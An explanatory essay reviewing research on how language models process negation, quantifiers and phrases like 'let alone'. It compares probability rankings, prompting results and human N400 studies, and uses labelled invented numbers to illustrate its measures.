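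In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into almost 43,000 incomplete statements of fact. The larger BERT's first choice was "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". It changed other answers, for example from "Toyota" after "Lexus is owned by" to "Ferrari" after "Lexus is not owned by". Its first choice stayed the same in 0.3% to 54% of cases, depending on the source of the facts. The order of all the candidate words usually changed less than its first choice did, and Kassner and Schütze concluded that such models mostly ignore negation. They also noticed that the chosen answer was generally somewhat less probable in the negated sentence. This is a shift in the right direction, but they mentioned it only to point out that no probability cutoff would separate right answers from wrong ones.

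Ettinger's robin test had only 18 pairs of sentences. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, built 770 similar pairs from templates and another 750 with the help of GPT-3. They measured how often adding "not" changed a model's first choice. The smaller BERT's first choice changed in 17% of Ettinger's pairs, 54% of the template pairs and 36% of the GPT-3 pairs.

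A model can change its first choice in response to "not" and still be wrong. The larger BERT's first choice was "bird" after "A robin is a" and "robin" after "A robin is not a". The choice changed, but "A robin is not a robin" is also false. Shivagunde and colleagues measured accuracy only on the affirmative sentences, so their larger sets don't show whether Ettinger's 0% on negated sentences would hold with more examples.

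### Separating the ranking from the shift

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured both the ranking and the direction of the shift. They wrote 162 questions and worded each in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has an affirmative prompt, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and a negated prompt that replaces "indeed" with "not". One answer suits the affirmative prompt ("frog") and another suits the negated prompt ("dog"). They tested six base models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters.

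Both measures use a model's preference for "dog" over "frog" after a prompt p:

D(p) = log P(dog | p) − log P(frog | p)

The preference is positive if "dog" is more probable and negative if "frog" is. The two measures are then

negated accuracy = share of pairs in which D(not) > 0

sensitivity = share of pairs in which D(not) > D(indeed)

A model passes the accuracy test if it ranks "dog" above "frog" after "not", but to pass the sensitivity test it only has to shift its preference toward "dog" when "not" is added. The next table uses invented numbers to show how a model can pass the sensitivity test and still fail the accuracy test.

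| Context | "frog" | "dog" | Preference for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a … | 0.32 | 0.005 | −6 bits |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a … | 0.08 | 0.04 | −1 bit |

Adding "not" shifts the preference by 5 bits toward the correct word, "dog", but "frog" is still twice as probable. The pair therefore counts as an error when measuring accuracy, even though it counts as a success when measuring sensitivity to "not".

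The real models did this in a large share of the pairs. The last column of the next table gives the results of an experiment described below.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
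| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

A sensitivity of 95% is evidence that a model with a negated accuracy near 50% isn't guessing, because it could not score that high if its word probabilities didn't depend on whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". Copies of OLMo-2 that its developers saved during training are further evidence against guessing. Negated accuracy fell steeply early in training, then rose again and leveled off. Zhou and colleagues think the model first learned to favor words like "frog" after any mention of amphibians.

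The sensitivity criterion is easier to meet than Gupta's comparisons of "few" and "most", which scored each word separately. A model can meet it even if "dog" becomes less probable after "not", as long as the probability of "frog" falls by more. A tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the shift could be random. They averaged it over all the pairs, then recalculated the average 500 times for each model, each time replacing both answers in every pair with arbitrary words. The real average was always larger than the random ones. So "not" does more than disturb word scores in general. But most arbitrary words have nothing to do with amphibians, so the check can't rule out that "not" merely lowers the probability of whatever words were likely without it.

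"Dog" is also only one of many right answers, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with several answers of each kind and averaged the scores. Accuracy on negated sentences rose slightly, to between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity was 97% to 99%.

Averaging doesn't completely solve this problem, because it compares a typical right answer with a typical wrong one, not the total probability of all the right answers with that of all the wrong ones. In the invented example, suppose nine other animals that aren't amphibians are each as probable as "dog" after "not". Together with "dog", they have a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.08 for "frog". The model would then usually continue the sentence correctly, even though it ranks "frog" above each right answer. Negated accuracy may therefore make these models look worse than they are.

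### Switching off late attention

To find out why the ranking so often stayed wrong, Zhou and colleagues changed how the models process a prompt. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and these models have between 28 and 42. In each layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. The model's prediction depends on the information that has reached the end of the prompt by the last layer.

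Zhou and colleagues switched off attention at the last position of the prompt from a chosen layer onward. That position could then use only information it had already collected, plus a meaningless marker at the start of the text. They tried every starting layer and reported results for the best one, which raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. That layer was always in the second half of the model, where accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to its normal level.

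They explain this as a shortcut in some of the attention in late layers, which raises the score of words related to "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Earlier layers have already processed "not", but the shortcut often outweighs their effect. If they are right, the same conflict between relatedness and meaning as in "discovered by the medication" also occurs inside the model.

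The improvement may be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they tested it on. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so shortcuts can't explain all the errors unless others operate in earlier layers.

### Two ways to reach "dog"

A model could produce "dog" in two ways. It could raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a single representation that favors other animals directly, which they call construction. They looked for both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

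In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify negated prompts almost perfectly from the hidden state at "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a few layers around layer 14 of Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. It rose when they switched off a few around layer 17, which fits the idea of a separate shortcut.

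They also converted the output of these middle layers into scores for words, as if it were the model's final prediction. The output favored "solid" after "not gas", "America" after "not in Asia", and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". These words depend on what "not" applies to, so they can't come from "not" alone. A general tendency to lower the scores of related words wouldn't produce them either.

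To measure how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another language model examine the ten highest-scoring words from each of nine layers. For more than 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas". For just over 30%, it found words related to the original idea among the lowest-scoring words. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on construction. The test behind the 80% figure is lenient, since a prompt needs only one match among 90 words. Running the same search on the affirmative prompts would show how often such matches occur without negation.

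*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also traced the response to "not" to middle layers, in a much smaller model. But switching off the same parts had the opposite effect on sentences from another source.

### Models that repeat their answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used prompting instead of comparing probabilities. They asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions covered facts, reasoning about fictional people and places, and images. The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Yoon and colleagues counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one:

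| Model | Repeated its original answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |

Llama and OLMo answered only the text questions. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less, the opposite of what Michaelov and Bergen found after "few". When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right type, such as another city.

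These are strange questions. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a chatbot might reasonably answer as if the "not" were a mistake. Yoon and colleagues didn't ask people the questions, so there is no human score to compare with these results.

Yoon and colleagues also don't say whether the two commercial models could reason, meaning work through intermediate steps, before answering. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6*, these models reason at a medium level by default, but developers can turn reasoning off. Anthropic also turns on a form of reasoning by default in Claude Sonnet 5. If Yoon and colleagues kept the default settings, both models could reason and still often repeated themselves. If they turned reasoning off, the results cover only answers given without it.

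Neither model is its company's best. Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" models of earlier GPT-5 families, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as a legacy model. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

### Why confident answers are harder to change

In the six open models, higher confidence in the original answer generally went with more repetition, though the strength of the pattern varied. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence by the average log probability of the answer's tokens. One might expect higher confidence to go with less repetition, since a model that assigns a high probability to "Madrid" as the capital of Spain should be able to avoid that word easily.

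The pattern makes sense if "not" shifts the preference by an amount that doesn't grow with the model's confidence. The next table uses invented numbers in which "not" always reduces the preference for the original answer over an alternative by 5 bits.

| Preference for the original answer without "not" | Preference with "not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | −2 bits | Changed |
| 6 bits | 1 bit | Repeated |
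| 9 bits | 4 bits | Repeated |

All three preferences move in the right direction, so sensitivity is 100%, but the answer changes in only one of the three cases. The same arithmetic applied to "mail" after "few".

Yoon and colleagues found signs of such a general shift inside Gemma 3-12B. Adding "not" changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the answer was. When they subtracted the average change from that state, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. The effect was weaker in some other models.

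Yoon and colleagues then compared successes with failures. One part of Gemma's attention appears to retrieve the original answer by focusing on words such as "Spain". When the model changed its answer, "not" reduced the share of attention on these words from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%, so the response to "not" was present but weaker. The researchers then artificially strengthened this response on a set of questions where the model had always repeated its answer, and the repetition rate fell from 100% to 58%.

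They also trained Gemma 3-12B to exaggerate its response to "not". For each question, they calculated how "not" changed the model's scores for possible answers. They multiplied this change until another answer scored higher than the original, by a wider margin where the model had been more confident, and trained the model to match the resulting scores. On new questions from the collection used in training, the model changed its answer in response to "not" 97% of the time, up from 58%. On the other five collections, the figure rose from 47% to 85%. Nearly all the new answers were still of the right type. The training mostly enlarged a change the model was already making, so its success suggests that the original change was often in the right direction but too small.

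It remains unclear why confident answers resist the change. Yoon and colleagues found that, in all four models they examined, the parts that retrieve the original answer supported it no more strongly in the failures than in the successes, so stronger support from those parts does not explain the pattern.

### Where the two explanations conflict

Both studies find that models respond to "not" even when they give the wrong answer, with some suppression of what is negated and some promotion of alternatives. They differ on how a model finds the alternative. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model derives an idea from the negated word, as when "not gas" leads to "solid". According to Yoon and colleagues, the model weakens the original answer and promotes a default answer of the right type, which is often the same whatever the original answer was. "Paris" then comes up because it is a default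 city, not because the model used information about Madrid to determine what to exclude, as some theories say people do.

The questions may explain part of this difference. "Not a gas" suggests a liquid or a solid, but "not the capital of Spain" suggests nothing in particular, so a model has little to construct. The models' training also differed, since Zhou and colleagues studied base models and the other study used models further trained to follow instructions.

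Promotion can also be hard to tell from suppression. Yoon and colleagues identified 256 small components of Gemma that seemed to promote the alternative answer. When they doubled the effect of "not" on these components, the alternative gained in the ranking only because its log probability fell by less than the original answer's, 1.1 compared with 8.3 (in natural logarithms).

The studies also disagree about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that outweighs a working response to "not". Yoon and colleagues think the response is too weak, or favors the answer that "not" rules out. These explanations are more similar than they sound, because a word's final score is roughly the sum of every layer's contribution. "Frog" can outrank the right word because late layers add too much to its score or because "not" subtracts too little, and correcting either could fix the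 ranking. The shortcut might be the same process that retrieves "Madrid" in the other study, with "not" only partly suppressing it. Trying both corrections on the same model and questions would show whether they fix the same errors.

### When the right answer is only a favorite

A wrong ranking can hide the fact that a model responds to "not", as it did for the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A right ranking can also make a model look better than it is. If a model ranks Paris above other capitals whatever the country, it can correctly answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, Italy or Japan without using any information about those countries, and it will fail only when asked about France.

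Yoon and colleagues produced an extreme case of this. As a comparison for their own method, they trained another copy of Gemma 3-12B on negated questions paired with answers borrowed from similar questions. On new questions from the same collection, this copy also changed its answer 97% of the time. But for each type of question, a single answer made up about 92% of its responses on average, compared with 9% before training. When the original answer was also this most common answer, the copy changed it only 19% of the time, down from 34%. A test without those questions would have given this model an almost perfect score for handling "not".

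## Does a wrong ranking show that a model lacks the meaning?

A model that ranks "bird" above "tree" after "A robin is not a" may have learned nothing about "not", or it may have learned what "not" does but fail to use it fully when predicting the next word. Something similar happens in people. In several experiments, the brain's first response to a word was unaffected by "not" or "no", even in sentences that participants then judged correctly.

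### The first response to a word

These experiments measure the N400, a brain response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is unexpected in its context, as "socks" is in "He spread the warm bread with socks". In *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019) note that the N400 also tends to be larger for words with higher surprisal, which makes it a rough human counterpart to a model's word probabilities.

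In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" one part at a time and asked whether each was true. Without "not", words like "vehicle" produced a larger N400 than words like "bird". With "not", words like "vehicle" still produced the larger N400, even though they now made the sentence true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the response reflected the mismatch between the two nouns, whether or not the sentence was negated. They proposed that readers first consider "A sparrow is a vehicle" and then deny it. This would also explain why people usually take longer to confirm a true negated sentence than to reject a false one.

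Ettinger's robin sentences came from this experiment. BERT preferred "bird" both with and without "not", so its rankings matched the first response of people who know that a robin isn't a tree.

*Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences* (Freunberger and Nieuwland, 2016) describes a 1992 study by Kounios and Holcomb, who used sentences such as "All rubies are gems" and "No rubies are spruces". Changing the quantifier from "all" to "no" had no effect on the N400 to the last word, but participants judged the sentences correctly once they had finished reading.

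In 2010, Urbach and Kutas found that quantifiers had a partial effect on the N400, using sentences that Michaelov and Bergen later gave to language models. After "groupies follow", the typical word "singers" produced a smaller N400 when the sentence began with "almost all" than with "almost no", while the N400 to the atypical word "boys" stayed the same. The quantifier shifted the response in the right direction but did not reverse the order. After negative quantifiers, typical words still produced a smaller N400 than atypical ones, although participants rated the sentences with typical words as less plausible. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in models, where "not" shifted the preference toward "dog" but often left "frog" ahead.

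### When the negation is worth saying

People rarely state trivial negations, such as "a sparrow is not a vehicle." In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) tested whether the N400 differs between true and false negated sentences when the negation is natural. They asked 30 students to rate how true and how natural a large set of sentences was, then chose 120 sets in which the true negated sentence was natural and 120 in which it was trivial. Other students read the sentences without having to judge them, and the analysis used data from 24 of them. The next table shows the negated sentences and the average rating for each kind.

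| Example | True? | Naturalness (1 to 5) | N400 to the last word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous … | Yes | 3.90 | Smaller |
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe … | No | 1.36 | Larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous … | Yes | 1.93 | Larger |
| Bulletproof vests aren't very safe … | No | 1.26 | Larger |

When the negation was natural, the N400 differed between words that made the sentence true and words that made it false as clearly as it did in sentences without "not". When the negation was trivial, both kinds of word produced similar responses. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers expect a word that makes the sentence both true and informative, such as "comfortable". Training on what people write should lead a model to give such words higher probability too, and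 BERT did far better on natural negated sentences than on trivial ones.

Naturalness may not be the whole explanation. "Safe" and "dangerous" are both related to bulletproof vests, while "tree" has much less to do with robins than "bird" does, so relatedness may have had more influence in the older experiment. Haase and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in relatedness with German sentences such as "George Clooney is not a singer", where the true and false words were both professions. After "not", the N400 still wasn't smaller for the true words than for the false ones. It tended to be larger, though not significantly. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that the N400 was insensitive to "not" even when the word could help participants guess the meanings of made-up words.

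People's N400 responses also depend on how the sentence is presented. Freunberger and Nieuwland played recordings of sentences such as "Practically no postmen prefer delivering mail when the weather is bad". True words produced a smaller N400 than false ones after both "practically all" and "practically no". In an earlier experiment, participants read the same sentences one word at a time, and this held for both quantifiers only when the word was fairly easy to predict. Readers and listeners presumably know the same meaning of "no", so the difference must come from how they use that meaning while processing the sentence.

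### Illusions and surprises

People also make mistakes about what they have read. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in *When Context Misleads*, using short Dutch stories from experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" makes sense only if the fruit she ate before was also an apple. The researchers measured the surprisal of "apple" in ten models.

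| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | Yes | Lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | No | Second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | No | Highest |

The models' surprisal depended mainly on what Megan had eaten. But an apple she had not eaten also made "apple" less surprising, so mentioning the word had some effect despite the negation. Human readers behave similarly. In the experiments that supplied the stories, a matching word made the incoherent versions easier to read, and in one experiment people also found them more acceptable. We wouldn't conclude from this that the readers don't know the word "not". Takmaz and colleagues also compared surprisal directly with eye movements for two of the models, and found that surprisal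 predicted how long people looked at the critical words.

In other cases, surprisal does not match how people read. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) used stories in which the context makes readers expect something unusual. After reading that Mary is a surprising person, people tend to find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, although the difference usually appears only at the end of the sentence. In nine Llama and Qwen models, words like "fork" were more probable when the context said "surprising" than when it said "boring". But on average, the ordinary word, such as "shovel", was still more probable than the unusual one in every model and in all four kinds of context tested.

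Liu and colleagues explain that no single odd tool is likely to overtake "shovel", because there are so many odd tools. A model can give odd tools more probability in total and still rank "shovel" above "fork", just as the animals that were not amphibians could together be more probable than "frog" while each ranked below it. When the researchers let models complete the sentences, the continuations became more varied and less typical, which the ranking of two words had not shown.

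People can't predict "fork" in particular either, so something other than its probability must make it easy for them to read. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) discusses another mismatch, in sentences that at first lead readers to the wrong grammatical structure. The tested models' surprisal rises where the structure becomes clear, but it can't fully account for how much readers slow down there. The N400 and reading times are therefore only loose guides to what a model's probabilities mean.

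The human experiments show that people can understand a sentence even when their expectations about its next word don't match its meaning. A wrong ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the meaning, but the experiments give no reason to believe that the model has it. We know that the participants understood "A sparrow is not a vehicle" because they could say whether it was true. We would need separate evidence of this kind for a model that ranks "bird" above "tree". The measures also differ in timing, because the N400 is an early stage of a process that continues after the word, while a model's probabilities are the end result of its calculations for one token, and any later correction has to come from further text.

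### Asking the model a question

The obvious way to get separate evidence is to ask the model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared answers to questions with direct measurements of probability in six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The next table shows how the paper tested whether a model prefers "arrow" to "interview" after "The archer released the".

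| Method | What comes before the scored word |
|---|---|
| Direct | Only the beginning of the sentence |
| Simple question | A question about which of the two words is more likely to come next, then the beginning of the sentence |
| Instruction | The same request, worded as an instruction to a writing assistant, then the beginning of the sentence |
| Complex question | The beginning of the sentence, then the question, then "Answer:" |

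A model that carried out the request perfectly would give the same probabilities in all four cases, because the question only asks for what the direct method measures. The models' probabilities differed, and the direct method nearly always scored highest. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models on sentences like the one about the archer.

Hu and Levy also tested grammar with 735 pairs of sentences. In one version, they asked the model whether each sentence was good English, and in the other, they showed it both sentences and asked which was better. Every model that scored above chance did better when shown both sentences. Across the tasks, the models' answers generally agreed less with the direct measurements as the prompts became less like predicting the next word.

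Answering a question also requires the model to interpret the request, apply it to the right sentence, and turn the result into an answer such as "2" or "Yes". An error in any of these steps can hide a correct preference. For example, a model that prefers the plausible one of two sentences by 2 bits may still answer "1" when the second sentence is the plausible one, if it prefers the answer "1" to "2" by 3 bits whatever the numbers stand for.

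| Position of the plausible sentence | Preference for the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 + 3 = 5 bits | Right |
| Second | 2 − 3 = −1 bit | Wrong |

When the two orders are equally common, the model's accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, even though the plausibility of the sentences affects every answer. Hu and Levy averaged over both orders, which stops a preference for "1" from raising the score, but the preference can still lower it.

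The direct method's higher scores don't prove that it measures meaning better. "Arrow" is strongly related to "archer", so a model could rank it above "interview" even if it has little information about what archers do. The comparison is fairer when both sentences contain the same words.

### The same sentences, five scores

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They tested the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, Falcon and MPT models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives Mistral's accuracy.

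| Method | Base | Trained to follow instructions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each sentence | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" (1 or 2) | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Chance is 25% in the last row because the model has to answer "yes" for the plausible sentence and "no" for the implausible one.

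Instruction-tuned Mistral did better with one question than with probability, but no better than guessing with another. The model and the sentences were the same, so the second result can't mean that the model had no information about who usually tutors whom. Falcon and MPT were at chance with every question, although their probabilities ranked 71% to 79% of the nanny pairs correctly. A researcher who only asked them questions would have missed what they had learned.

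Training models to follow instructions did not generally improve their probability rankings. It lowered Mistral's score on the nanny pairs and made little difference in most other cases. Kauf and colleagues had thought it might help by reducing the effect of unusual events being overrepresented in text.

The questions closely resembled those people had answered in earlier studies, but the researchers didn't give the models examples or search for the best wording. They also tested only small models from 2023. Today's commercial systems answer simple questions like these much more reliably, so the scores are out of date. The study still shows that a method can fail on a model that has the relevant information.

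### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may say "The keys to the cabinet is missing" and still know that the verb should be "are." Hu and Levy propose a similar distinction for language models, in which competence is the information in a model's probabilities for sentences and performance is how the model responds to prompts. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

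Roni Katzir had rejected this kind of defense in 2023. A tired speaker can recover with rest or a second look, but a model computes its probabilities the same way every time. Katzir therefore argued that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence, and that "further time and resources are of no use" to it.

A more general reason to count wrong answers against a model is that understanding a sentence should also help with tasks other than continuing it. Someone who understands "Few postmen carry cash" can say whether it would be easy to find one who does, or whether a robber would be likely to get cash from one. If a model has the right preference between two words but can't answer any such question, it can use its information about "few" to predict text but for little else. It would be generous to call this understanding. Wrong answers also matter in practice, because people who use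 a model rely on what it writes.

This objection is strong only when a model fails with many kinds of question rather than a single wording, as Mistral's scores show. People's responses also depend on the task. In a 2015 experiment that Freunberger and Nieuwland describe, people read a supporting sentence such as "Alex was an unusual toddler" before "Few children prefer vegetables". The N400 then followed plausibility after both "few" and "most", but only when participants did not have to judge the sentences' plausibility.

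Another problem with identifying competence with sentence probabilities is that a model has many probabilities, and they can conflict. In their second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail". This makes sense if an earlier sentence says that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween, but not if it only says that Anna was a very cute child. For 100 such items, they checked how often the sensible context gave the higher probability to a key word, such as "beak", and how often it did so for the whole sentence.

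Scoring the word, the six models were right 90% to 99% of the time. Scoring the sentence, they were right 76% to 84% of the time. The difference comes from the words after "beak". Once the odd word has appeared, a model quickly adjusts, and it sometimes finds the rest of the sentence easier to predict in the context that doesn't explain the beak. These invented surprisals show how this can reverse the result:

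| Context | "beak" | "and a bright yellow tail" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl dressed up as a canary | 6 bits | 30 bits | 36 bits |
| Anna was a very cute child | 12 bits | 23 bits | 35 bits |

The context makes "beak" 64 times as probable, as it should, but makes the whole sentence slightly less probable. A researcher who scored only sentences would conclude that the model had failed to use the context. Even if competence can be inferred from probabilities, the researcher has to choose which ones to compare, and a wrong ranking of sentences may reflect that choice more than the model's competence.

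### Models whose probabilities are hidden

Researchers can make these comparisons only if they can obtain the probability of any word they choose. If a company's system returns probabilities only for the words it writes, or for the few most probable alternatives, a test word such as "oil" will often be missing. Scoring a whole sentence requires the probability of every token in it.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and get all its probabilities, but access to a commercial model's probabilities depends on the company and can end suddenly. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models at the time. Two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023, OpenAI also stopped letting users get the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its remaining GPT-3.5 models. In 2024, Kauf and colleagues wrote that access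 was becoming more restricted for newer models. In 2026, *CxMP* had to use prompting instead for GPT-5.

As a result, most evidence about rankings, including the results on "not" and on "guest" and "medication", comes from models that are small or several years old. Larger open-weight models can supply some of the missing evidence, but a ranking in one of them doesn't reveal the ranking in a commercial model with different training. When a model's probabilities are hidden, researchers have only its answers to questions, which place extra demands on the model. They can't check whether the probabilities shifted in the right direction despite a wrong answer, as they did in the experiments on "not".

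### One step or many

Katzir's claim that more time doesn't help a model is true of a single prediction. For each token, a model carries out a fixed series of calculations and stops. But if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, each step becomes part of the context for the next. A model asked to name an animal that is not an amphibian could first write that frogs are amphibians and therefore don't qualify. It then no longer has to work out the effect of "not" in one step when it chooses its answer. Hu and Levy mentioned in 2023 that such steps can correct errors, and developers have since trained many models to produce them.

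Liu and colleagues found a difference of this kind in the stories about surprising people. The models' next-word probabilities kept favoring the shovel, but when the researchers asked reasoning models for explicit judgments, they showed the human pattern, including the preference for the fork after "surprising". This pattern appeared reliably only when the context made it clear that something unusual was coming, and not with subtler cues such as the sentence structure "What she was digging the hole with was". Liu and colleagues conclude that the models probably work out afterward what is informative, and that their next-word predictions don't already contain it.

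Mathematical proofs are a much harder test of logical words. "For every number there is a larger number" is true, but "There is a number larger than every number" is false, and only the order of "every" and "there is" differs. A long proof contains many such distinctions, and relatedness can't help with them because both versions are about the same things. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

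A system that relied on which words usually occur together could not produce such a proof, because the checker would reject any step that confused "all" with "some" or dropped a "not". Models working at length can therefore use the formal counterparts of these words very precisely. If Claude ranked "mail" above "oil" after "Few postmen carry", it would be hard to argue that the ranking showed a general inability to handle quantifiers.

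The proof leaves other possibilities open. Lean gives "not" and "for all" explicit rules, while "few" is vague. A model working with a checker can also discard failed attempts and try again, which a single prediction doesn't allow. And the models that ranked "frog" above "dog" after "not an amphibian" were far smaller than the ones that prove theorems. To find out whether those smaller models would choose correctly if they could reason first, researchers would have to test them on the same items with and without reasoning.

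## How can a comparison isolate the contribution of a logical word?

To isolate what a word contributes, a researcher has to change that word, keep everything else the same, and know in advance which way the probabilities should move. Two of the experiments above came close to this. Gupta removed the quantifier from "Few postmen carry mail", and Zhou and colleagues measured how "not" shifted the preference between "dog" and "frog". But a model could often pass their tests if "few" or "not" merely made the most obvious word less probable. A better test would include items for which lowering that word's probability is the wrong response.

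In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built such a test around "let alone" and three similar phrases, "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". A person who says "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid" puts the two foods on a scale and implies he is even less likely to like squid. Like a logical word, "let alone" does this whatever the two things are. It is also rare, occurring about four times per million tokens in the training data of the Olmo 3 models.

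### Subtracting the effect of "or"

Each item has an opening sentence, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", and two follow-ups. One is "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one", and the other has "harder" instead of "easier". The opening implies the version with "easier". But a model might give that version a higher probability just because it has learned that tiny rocks are easier to lift, or because "easier" is the more frequent word.

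The researchers therefore score both follow-ups again after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which doesn't say which rock is harder to lift. For each opening sentence c, they calculate

preference(c) = surprisal(implausible follow-up | c) − surprisal(plausible follow-up | c)

The preference is positive if the plausible follow-up is more probable. They then subtract one preference from the other:

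shift = preference(let alone) − preference(or)

This is a difference of differences, since each preference is a difference between two surprisals. Anything that affects the follow-ups equally after both openings cancels out, including knowledge about rocks and the frequency of "easier". The next table shows the calculation with invented surprisals.

| Opening sentence | "… is easier …" | "… is harder …" | Preference for "easier" |
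|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one. | 20 bits | 23 bits | 3 bits |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. | 22 bits | 28 bits | 6 bits |

The shift is 3 bits in the right direction, so the model passes. It would have ranked "easier" first even without "let alone", but that doesn't count toward the result. As with the measure Zhou and colleagues used for "not", it doesn't matter that both follow-ups become less probable.

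The subtraction doesn't remove every side effect of the phrase. For example, "let alone" might make "harder" more probable wherever the phrase appears. To guard against this, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues made "easier" the right word in half of the items and "harder" in the other half, so a model with this bias would score 50%. They also balanced the order in which the follow-up mentions the two things.

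### When the phrase contradicts common sense

A model could still pass every item like the one above if "let alone" only strengthened its existing expectations. This could happen if people mostly use the phrase in familiar comparisons, so that a model learns to expect a commonsense continuation after it.

The researchers therefore also swapped the order of the rocks. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" is an odd thing to say, but it implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. The right follow-up is now the implausible one. A model passes if "let alone" reduces its preference for the plausible follow-up, even if that follow-up still ranks higher.

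In the next table, four imaginary models all prefer the plausible follow-up by 3 bits after "or".

| What "let alone" does in the model | Preference when the phrase agrees with common sense | Preference when it contradicts common sense | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 3 bits | Neither, apart from chance |
| Strengthens expectations | 5 bits | 5 bits | Plausible items only |
| Weakens expectations | 1 bit | 1 bit | Implausible items only |
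| Ranks the two things | 5 bits | 1 bit | Both |

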